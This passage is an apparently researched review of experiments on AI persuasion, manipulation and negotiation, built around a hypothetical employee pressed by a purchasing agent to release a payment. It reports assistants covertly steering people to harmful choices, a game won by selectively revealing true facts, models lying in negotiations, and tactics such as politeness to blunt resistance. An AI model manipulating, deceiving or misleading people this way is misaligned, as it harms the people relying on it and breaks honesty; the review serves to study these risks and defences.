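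Each participant read three hypothetical problems, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. One harmful option, for example, was a tracker that looked cheap but locked the buyer into a subscription. The participant rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

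Roughly a third of the assistants tried to help. Another third secretly tried to steer the participant to a particular harmful option, and were promised 100 points if the participant chose it, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The rest had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All the assistants had some information about the participant's personality.

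| Assistant | Moved to a harmful purchase | Moved to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secret target | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Secret target and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The effects are large, around 30 percentage points in both kinds of problem. The exact size for purchases is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a secret target, which would make the difference about 27 points rather than 33.

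The tactics added nothing measurable to harmful choices, but they may have made the assistant easier to detect. In written feedback on the purchases, 13.2% of people with the manipulative assistant that didn't use the tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant did. This is weak evidence, because each group had about 39 people and the difference is roughly five people versus eleven. Most people in both groups still called their assistant helpful.

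The participants had no resistance to overcome, so this experiment doesn't show manipulation beating resistance. They had asked an apparently helpful assistant for advice on an imaginary person's problem, about products with no brand names that they couldn't look up, and a wrong choice had no consequences for them. The experiment does show that people can't easily protect themselves from an adviser whose goal they don't know. If Ruth's firm gave her an assistant of her own for payment decisions, and someone tampered with its instructions, her scepticism about messages from purchasing wouldn't help her.

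### Why an earlier review found a tie

AI persuaders clearly beat humans in the 2026 experiments, but older experiments show almost no difference on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. It measures each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the AI group and the human group divided by the spread (standard deviation) of people's answers. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, a value of 0.02 is a difference of half a point.

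A still earlier review by Huang and Wang had reached much the same result. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, the review's 121 experiments showed that AI and humans were about equally effective at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was somewhat less effective at changing people's intentions.

The tie was real at the time, but the evidence for it is now dated in two ways. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so their newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 also tested a single written message, often under 200 words. An AI has no advantage in speed or volume over a person who has time to draft 200 words. The debaters later held their own against the slowed-down AI in a similar situation, so the two results may be more consistent than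 they first appear.

The average effect was near zero, but that average describes few of the 12 results well, because some set-ups favoured AI and others favoured humans. About 76% of the variation between the results (a statistic called I²) reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

Hölbling and colleagues tested which features mattered and found that none was significant on its own. When they analysed the AI model, subject and format together, these explained 82% of the differences, and back-and-forth conversations favoured AI more than single messages did. But that analysis estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and it also ranks GPT-3 and 3.5 above GPT-4. They warn that it may be fitting noise, which seems right.

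### What it cost to agree

In all of the 2025 and 2026 experiments here, people gave up almost nothing by saying yes, and that matters more for Ruth than any difference between the experiments. Moving a slider from 40 to 60 took no sacrifice. Signing a petition took a minute and brought some unwanted email. The donors gave away part of a pound that the researchers had just handed them. In the earlier blackmail example, Ruth lost 20 points by releasing the payment, or 60 if she lost her job over it, and none of these researchers asked participants to give up anything close to that. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to higher stakes.

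Participants also had little reason to hold out. Those in the British experiments had chosen to take part and earned about £12 an hour. In the debater and canvasser experiments, participants could end the conversation after the second turn, but people who want to be paid for a study will usually sit through it. The researchers also excluded anyone who dropped out before the conversation or failed an engagement check. This is standard practice and makes the estimates cleaner, but it removes people who don't engage, such as an employee who never opens the message.

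The participants had little outside help in resisting persuasion. They mostly made up their minds alone, right after hearing one side from an unfamiliar source. Ruth, by contrast, can phone her manager, ask a colleague or wait until tomorrow.

Some of these limits worked against the AI, which usually had a single conversation, knew little about the person and had no standing with them. A purchasing agent that had been helping Ruth with her invoices for a year would start from a better position than any persuader in these experiments, and so would a colleague she trusts. None of the experiments compared AI with a trusted colleague. It is also unknown how much of the 13.9 points would remain if someone could lose her job by agreeing, and it could be close to none.

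## Whether knowing the person helps, and when people resist

An agent that can make dozens of claims in 15 minutes may not need to know anything about Ruth. But it could also personalise its message by studying her first and choosing arguments that suit her. Simon notes that people have worried about personalisation since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to profile voters.

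How Ruth could protect herself depends on whether AI persuades mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person. If it does, keeping her personal details from the agent would help a lot. If the same arguments work on nearly everyone, doing so would help little, and she would need another way to resist.

### What made 19 models more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared personalisation with several other ways of making a model more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of 707 political positions and explained their view in writing. They then had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, which argued for the position, and rated their agreement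 again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its knowledge of the person, so they could estimate what each one added.

| What changed | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
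| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, which each company trains differently, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a mass of text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add.

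The researchers also post-trained open models themselves. Training them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations didn't detectably make them more persuasive, but using a reward model did. This second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need a large company's resources.

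A reward model is a forecaster, so forecasting did help these systems persuade. Its forecasts were based on the conversation so far, and adding information about the person being persuaded helped little.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three forms of personalisation. They put the person's first rating and written explanation into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations accompanied by this information plus nine further details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. They also gave the same information to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect that was 8.5 points without it, making the models about 5% more persuasive. None of the three methods added more than one point.

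An average effect this small could still include a large effect on a few people, but it would be little help to anyone hoping to overcome most people's resistance.

The results for different instructions point the same way. Of the eight sets tested, the plainest just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens to them, did worse than the plain instruction. So did moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own values. Both strategies depend on paying attention to the individual, while using facts and evidence hardly requires it. Models from 2024 and 2025 may just have been bad at carrying out the two strategies.

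Persuading with facts reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, and it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive.

They then used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of features. The average effect in these was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed with the position beforehand. Across all conditions, the figures were 9.4 and 15.2. Opponents moved further than average, partly because someone who starts at 20 has much more room to move up than someone who starts at 80. But as in the other opinion experiments, these people lost nothing by changing their minds.

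### A smaller study that seemed to disagree

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks very different. The researchers had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the researchers gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and they instructed GPT-4 to make "astute" use of these details.

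Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. The table shows how much each kind of opponent raised the odds of a rating closer to the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal details about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal details | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 | +22% | −16% to +77% |
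| GPT-4 with personal details | +81% | +26% to +161% |

An 81% increase turns even odds into 1.81 to 1. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 therefore beat the human about 64% of the time (1.81/2.81) when it had personal details.

Only the last row is clearly different from zero, but that doesn't show that the personal details made the difference. Testing that requires comparing the two GPT-4 rows with each other. The original article did so and reported a significant advantage for personalisation (P = 0.04). In September 2026 the same team withdrew that claim because of a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The corrected estimate is that personal details raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, but the interval runs from −3% to +128% and P is 0.07. The team now says this comparison can't establish an advantage for personalisation. GPT-4 with personal details still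 beat the humans.

With that correction, the two studies hardly conflict. We can convert Salvi's result into points on a 100-point scale if we assume that people who begin with the same rating end up with a standard deviation of 20 points. We take the logarithm of the odds ratio, divide it by 1.81 (the standard deviation of the logistic curve behind such models) and multiply by 20. This gives an estimate of about 4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 9, which includes the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, too few to tell a tiny benefit from a large one.

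Personal details may also really have helped more in the debates. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4, and they suspect that the personal details changed which issues it raised. A model that can raise every issue benefits less from help choosing among them. Participants were also defending a side they hadn't chosen, so their messages probably revealed less of what they really thought than an ordinary conversation would.

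Evidence for personalisation also comes from written messages that leave little room for many facts. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. In four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages influenced people more than ones that weren't personalised. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a test of AI replies to toxic users on Reddit. Raters thought replies that drew on the user's history were more likely than generic ones to bring the user back to civil discussion, though these ratings don't show whether users actually changed their behaviour.

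If this explanation is right, an agent with one short email to write would gain more from knowing Ruth than an agent with half an hour of her attention would. But none of these experiments varied both message length and personal information, so this is still a guess.

### A game with three proposals

Demographics and survey answers are a crude way to know someone. A better test would tell the persuader exactly what it needs to know about the other person's mind, or make it find out by asking. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game that does this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of what they know and want. Planning theory of mind is using that understanding to work out how to change what someone does.

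In the game, a persuader wants a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. In one example, the proposals are AI policies that affect safety, speed of development and public trust. Suppose the target wants more of all three, and gives a proposal one point for each improvement it knows about and minus one for each harm. The totals below are invented, but they follow the game's rules.

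| What the target knows | A | B | C | Target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader who wants A has to reveal exactly the two facts in the middle row and keep quiet about the benefits of B. Revealing only one of them produces a tie, and telling the target everything sends it to B. (The winning strategy consists entirely of true statements, yet it leads the target away from the proposal that would suit it best.)

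In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask or infer.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are damaging and five don't matter. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both damaging facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both needed facts come up among the remaining seven. The product peaks at about 7.5%, at six facts.

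Moore and colleagues ran the game in three experiments, each with human persuaders and with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

1. The target was a "rational" bot. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and it changed its choice only if the facts it had learned made another proposal better by its own values.
2. The targets were people. The researchers told them which values to adopt and paid them a $1 bonus for making the best choice by those values.
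3. The targets were people acting on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders succeeded | o3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
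| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot with hidden values, o3 did no better than random guessing. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 versus 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). When it could see the bot's values, it easily worked out what to reveal. So its weakness was in finding out those values, or in planning to do so.

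That weakness mattered much less against people. o3 succeeded more often than the human persuaders in all four comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear only in the two revealed conditions. The samples were small, and the 94% comes from 18 games. The researchers excluded many other games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values the target was supposed to have.

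### How o3 won without asking

Moore and colleagues checked what the bot would have done if it had received the same facts that o3 gave people in the second experiment. In the hidden condition, o3 won over the people in 51% of games but would have won over the bot in 2%. Given what they had learned, people practically never chose something worse for themselves than the bot would have, so the difference wasn't simply due to mistakes. In 20% of games they picked a different option that was equally good, and in 19% they picked one that turned out to be better.

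This makes o3's success rates less alarming. When two options look equally good, the bot keeps its first choice, whereas a person may go along with the persuader because they lose nothing by it. People also volunteered what they cared about, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment. Sometimes the persuader's proposal was good for both sides. Much of o3's success was therefore with people who had little reason to refuse.

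At least in the third experiment, some of the success had another source, because a persuader could also try to change what people valued. In one game, o3 seems to have done this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. In that experiment's hidden games, o3 revealed about five facts per game and asked only 0.6 questions per game. So a persuader can do well with people while hardly trying to learn what they think.

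Knowing what the target valued and hadn't heard helped o3 enormously against the bot. Against people with their own values, it raised success from 43% to 94%, far more than the fraction of a point gained in the British experiments. But that increase was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games, and the smaller increase in the second experiment (from 51% to 66%) was never significant. The game also gave the persuader a different kind of information from the British experiments. A persuader in the game can use it to work out which two facts to reveal, whereas nobody can deduce from a person's age, party and rating which fact about immigration would change their mind.

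This suggests that Ruth should be careful about what she volunteers. If she tells the agent she would release the payment as long as someone else took the blame, she reveals what might persuade her before it asks. If she just said no, the agent would have to ask for that information, and o3 rarely asked. She could also resist better than the bot, which answered every question honestly, because she doesn't have to.

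These results will date quickly, because the experiments used a version of o3 from April 2025 and newer models may be much better at asking questions. Moore and colleagues also caution that o3 may have failed for reasons other than a poor understanding of minds, such as trouble with planning several steps ahead or with a partner so unlike the cooperative people whose text it learned from. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence that current systems can't read a reluctant person. The finding that o3 could persuade people without reading them is more likely to hold for newer models, because gaining other abilities doesn't require losing that one.

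### Why people argue less with a machine

Resistance also depends on who people think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to a person argued back. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also easier to persuade.

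Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in arguing with a machine they don't expect to persuade. When people argue, they come up with reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief and makes them harder to persuade than if they had just listened.

Three variations support this account. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its relative advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer. Together, these results are better evidence for the account than a correlation between arguing less and changing one's mind more. Tomaino describes the direction of the effects but not their size, so it isn't clear how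 much arguing protects people.

The debates that Salvi and colleagues ran fit this pattern. The researchers told participants to be as persuasive as possible, the kind of goal that made people argue more in Tomaino's experiments, and GPT-4 without personal details had no clear advantage over a human. Participants tended to move away from their opponent's side in every condition except against GPT-4 with personal details. Defending a randomly assigned position for ten minutes apparently made people like it more. GPT-4's weak results could also have other causes, such as its age and its short messages.

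Arguing back therefore keeps Ruth in the conversation, which gives the agent more chances to persuade her, but it also makes her rehearse her reasons for refusing. She could presumably rehearse them away from the agent by explaining to a colleague why the payment needs another signature.

People can also resist by dismissing the source. A University of Michigan study of this, with lead authors Atakan Atamer and Olivia Pinto, appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 American adults each considered one of three personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning.

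Support made people more confident, but a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. Those who read a challenge thought the AI was more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions, and they were less interested in using it for such conversations again.

This seems to contradict the political experiments, where AI changed opponents' views substantially. But the Michigan participants read a response to their reasoning instead of having a long conversation. Whether to forgive someone also depends less on facts than tax policy does, so a model that persuades by supplying facts has fewer relevant ones to offer. And the lack of a significant drop in confidence doesn't prove that confidence was unchanged.

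The purchasing agent could use the difference between support and challenge. Agreeing with Ruth may persuade her more than any argument if she is already inclined to make an exception. But if she is sure the rule applies, telling her she is wrong may only make her think less of the agent.

### Labels, warnings and practice

Labelling AI messages has done little to reduce persuasion so far. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. In the debates, about three in four of GPT-4's opponents identified it without any label. People who believed they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side (interval 3% to 83%). Salvi and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since people may find it easier to concede to a machine, or may guess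 that an unusually good argument came from one.

Tomaino's experiments support the first explanation, because the researchers decided what the AI claimed to be. They also suggest that a label could backfire in a conversation, since believing that the other side was an AI made people stop arguing. A label that invited people to challenge the system might do better. Labels also have other uses. For example, Ruth's firm may want her to know that a message came from software so that she checks it against the file.

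Forewarning goes further by telling people in advance that someone will try to change their minds, which gives them time to think of objections. In the election experiments described earlier, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and American voters still moved by 2 to 3 points. A warning therefore isn't enough to prevent persuasion, though it may still reduce it. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with similar people who weren't warned.

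Inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s, adds practice. People first meet a weakened version of an argument together with a rebuttal, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form of a disease. Ruth's firm could show its staff a fake message about a supplier who will stop deliveries on Monday, and have them practice replying that every payment needs two signatures.

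This method is difficult to use against a conversational AI, which can produce far more claims than a training session could cover and can try another as soon as one fails. Rehearsing a rule should therefore work better than rehearsing answers to particular claims. None of the experiments above tested this, since they measured the effects on people who had not prepared.

### Pressure, and being paid to hold out

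People sometimes refuse a request because of the pressure itself. Psychologists call this reactance, a term Jack Brehm introduced in 1966. When people feel that someone is trying to take away their freedom to choose, they want to reassert it, and may do so by rejecting a request they would otherwise have accepted. Scriven's contrary chooser, who turns down a good offer to spoil a prediction, is an extreme case.

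Unlike arguing back, reactance doesn't depend on the quality of the argument. "You have to release this today" may provoke it even if the deadline is real, and an invented deadline may not if the agent adds "it's entirely up to you." An agent could therefore reduce reactance by being polite, and one that learned from thousands of conversations would probably discover this by itself. This makes reactance an unreliable defence against a patient, friendly system.

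The backfire in Salvi's debates isn't good evidence of reactance, because participants were arguing for an assigned side, and that alone can harden an opinion. To isolate reactance, researchers would have to present the same argument with and without pressure.

Few of these participants had instructions or a financial reason to resist. Salvi and colleagues told theirs to argue, but paid them about $3 whether or not they changed their minds. In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, targets had a reason to be careful because they could earn $1 for the best choice, though their average bonus was only 9 cents. But the instructions also told them to listen to the other player, which is nearly the opposite of telling them to resist.

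Money did help people resist bad advice in experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*. They gave 3,132 people difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. This happened whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen without their asking.

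When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the AI's advice less, followed it less and got more answers right. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. So the rewards and penalties reduced the AI's influence but didn't remove it. However, the AI in these experiments only gave answers and didn't argue with anyone who doubted them.

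Paying people to be right is also different from paying them to refuse. Someone who earns money for accuracy should change their mind if an AI gives good reasons. Ruth may lose her job for giving in even if everything the agent tells her is true, because a real supplier deadline doesn't remove the need for a second signature on the payment. The closest comparison is the AI-box game, in which the gatekeeper's only task was to keep refusing, but a human played the AI.

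## Experiments in which people and AI systems negotiate

In bargaining experiments, people have a reason to resist that most persuasion experiments lacked, because any concession reduces their own pay. Researchers can also measure exactly how much money someone gave up by refusing a deal. However, many studies of AI negotiation include no people, and an agent that beats another program may not beat a person.

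### Offers to a machine, and refusals

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues had 78 people in Osaka play their three-stage game, in which players bargain over 100 points and the equilibrium offer is 16. A third of them played ten rounds against each other. The rest played against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that retained information within a round but not between rounds. For half of the people who faced the AI, its points were worth nothing to anyone, while for the other half, its earnings could become another participant's pay.

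| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer people made | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people refused | 14.7% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, but they refused unfair offers from the AI as often as unfair offers from a person. Like many refusals between people, these could not earn the person who refused any more. The AI's opening offer was 40 points in 128 of 130 cases, and after refusing, even getting all 100 points at the next stage would have been worth only 40. When the AI's points were worthless, refusing didn't hurt anyone else either. People still turned down 18 of the AI's 130 opening offers.

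In the later rounds, people came to accept nearly all of the AI's unfair offers, while acceptance between human players had changed only modestly. By rounds 6 to 10, people were significantly more likely to accept an unfair offer from the AI than from another person. Fu and colleagues suggest that people came to see a human's low offer as a deliberate slight and the AI's as less blameworthy. People may also just have noticed that the AI always offered 40. Those who had bargained with the AI also reported less anger and disappointment afterwards. If anger helps people stick to a refusal, as Frank argued, they may be less likely to keep refusing a machine.

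Refusals fell the most, to 2.4%, when the AI's earnings could go to another person. In that condition, participants had a 50% chance of receiving their own earnings, and otherwise received what an AI had earned against somebody else. This halved the average cost of refusing, which should have made refusing more tempting. Fu and colleagues think people held back because refusing might now hurt someone. The rule could also have made people care less about each round and accept whatever they were offered. Many participants said the rule had not strongly affected their decisions, and it didn't make participants more generous when they made the offers.

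If the first explanation is right, Ruth's purchasing agent has an easy and honest tactic, which is to mention the people at the supplier who are waiting for the money.

GPT-5.4 did little to test how low an offer people would accept. Its offers of 40 were accepted 86% of the time and earned it about 52 points at the first stage. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so it couldn't learn that people had become more willing to accept and lower its offers in response. As a responder, it also refused offers at a loss to itself, as people tend to do. It turned down 20 opening offers when its points were worthless, and each time it then proposed a deal that would have left it with less than the offer it had refused.

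Other experiments give mixed results on whether people hold out more against a machine. In a repeated ultimatum game run by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fu and colleagues, participants refused disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a human, but refused advantageous ones less often. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, describe a one-off version in which people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. TechRound reports that in a University College Dublin experiment, people playing for real money took a worse deal from an AI than from a person more often than expected, the opposite of Borthakur's result. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judge it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human, which fits Borthakur's result better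 than Dublin's. An AI bargainer therefore couldn't safely assume that people will raise or lower the minimum they accept when they learn that it is an AI.

### The cost of an AI label

The evidence on what people offer is more consistent, and it shows that they offer less to AI. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes experiments by Fabian Dvorak's team in which over 3,000 people played five two-player games. Fu and colleagues report that proposers in the ultimatum game offered less when a language model decided whether to accept.

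An AI might get lower offers because it bargains differently from a person. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ruled out that explanation by having people make every decision. Their 2,234 American participants played online in groups of three, and each saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI". Nobody knew their own label, so players couldn't adjust to it directly.

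In each of ten rounds, a group of three people had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players were labelled "Human" or "AI", but all were people playing by the same rules. In groups with both labels, first offers gave "Human" opponents 0.73 points more than "AI" opponents. "AI" players in these groups earned an average of £0.73 a round, about 18% less than the £0.88 average for "Human" players.

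A player can lose out by being left out of a deal or by getting a smaller share of it. "AI" players took part in 83.5% of final agreements and earned £0.87 when they did, while "Human" players took part in 88.2% and earned £1.00. The gap can therefore be divided up, using the averages of the two groups:

- Being left out more often cost about 0.047 × £0.93, or 4p a round.
- Worse terms cost about £0.12 × 0.86, or 11p a round.

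Most of the loss came from deals the "AI" players had agreed to. Godazgar and colleagues found a gap of about 12p even in rounds where all three players accepted the split.

Describing the AI as a delegate bargaining for a human barely narrowed the gap, which was 16p when the AI was supposedly independent and 15p when it was supposedly a delegate, though the data don't quite rule out a modest difference. This agrees with the Osaka result that people didn't offer more when a human would benefit. People seem to consider the beneficiary when a refusal would harm that person, but much less when dividing the money.

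An AI negotiator thus seems to start at a disadvantage if people know it is an AI, which gives its operator a reason to hide that fact. The experiment can't show whether a skilled AI could overcome this disadvantage by bargaining well, since the "AI" players had only ordinary human skill.

### GPT-5 against business students

Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and quantity with LLM suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the results in most conditions resembled those between two people. The LLM suppliers got higher prices and more of the profit when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers. The AI did best where it couldn't converse, which is striking because AI persuasion seems to depend heavily on producing a lot of text.

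*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by using better human negotiators, students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school. The students bargained by text with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. Each negotiation lasted at most six rounds, and each side had private information about its own priorities and alternatives.

They scored the result using only the final contract terms. The "pie" is what a deal is worth to both sides together beyond what they would get by walking away. If a seller would accept as little as $400,000 for a building and a buyer would pay up to $500,000, the pie is $100,000, and a price of $440,000 gives the buyer 60% of it.

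In a negotiation case about the price of a property, GPT-5 won an average of 60.3% of the value at stake against students across 68 completed deals. It won a significantly larger share than the students both with and without extra prompts that made it track what the other side wanted and plan each round. The prompts made no significant difference to its share.

The 60.3% excludes failed negotiations. About 92% of sessions ended in a deal, so if the rest count as zero, GPT-5 got roughly 56% of the available surplus and the students 37%. The students always played the seller, so any advantage the case gives buyers is part of GPT-5's lead. Zhu and colleagues had no pairs of students play the same case for comparison.

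The second case was a job offer with seven issues, such as salary and start date, where both sides can gain by trading an issue they care little about for one they care about more. Students played both roles against GPT-5, which had the extra prompts. They had just had lessons on this kind of negotiation, and the case was their final assignment. The students took 53.8% of the pie in 40 completed deals, but chance could easily produce that difference from an even split (p = 0.27).

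GPT-5 therefore did better than trained students at haggling over one number, though how much better is uncertain, and about as well as they did in the richer case. "MBA-level" in the paper's title is a fair description of these results, but GPT-5 was far from getting whatever it wanted. In the job case, the average student held out for an even split or better.

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with each other. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40% and GPT-5.2 about 34%, compared with 11% for Grok 4. The rates were often higher when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 23% in cases with several issues to 50% in the price case. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share, but those opponents were AIs, and a person who caught a lie might end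 the negotiation.

### Aggressive offers that often fail

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player trading game to show that a good forecaster shouldn't expect every offer to succeed. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. The other colours are worth between 10 cents and $1, and their values are private and differ between players. Players take turns proposing a swap, for a total of nine proposals. If both of the other players accept, the software picks one of them at random.

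The researchers compared 216 people with two language models and a purpose-built Bayesian agent. This agent starts by treating every possible set of values as equally likely and proposes the trade with the highest expected profit. After each reply, it rules out every set of values that would have led to a different reply.

To see why such an agent gets so many refusals, suppose it values blue chips at 90 cents each and wants all ten of someone else's on the first turn.

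| Green chips offered | Profit if someone accepts | Chance that someone accepts | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.00 | 69% | $2.77 |
| 9 | $4.50 | 63% | $2.82 |
| 8 | $5.00 | 56% | $2.78 |

The best of these offers fails 37% of the time. When it fails, the agent loses only a turn and learns that both other players value blue chips at 45 cents or more.

Bayesian agents got 74–80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of chip colours. People and GPT-4o got 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 42–45%. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

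These percentages measure what each group gained together, and every group contained only one kind of player, so no person ever faced a Bayesian agent. The agent assumes that others accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off, which was true by design when all three players were Bayesian agents. People who turn down 40 points out of 100 don't fit that assumption, so the same proposals would probably have failed more often with them. The agent would also have misinterpreted their refusals, attributing them to a high valuation when people actually disliked the terms. The two language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

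### Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted

Qian's Bayesian agents followed a programmed rule for turning what they learned into offers, but a language model has to work out for itself how to do that. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models can do this in negotiations where the buyer and seller were both copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba.

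The two agents had to agree on ten terms for the sale of a car, including price, delivery date, warranty and interior. For each negotiation, the researchers randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. An agent's score was 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for its ideal deal.

In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of what the other side considered critical, important or flexible. In the prompt, the researchers told these agents to use the list by demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed, while leaving the other side just enough to accept. An agent that followed these instructions perfectly would keep nearly all the gains, as the informed proposer does in the ultimatum game. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition.

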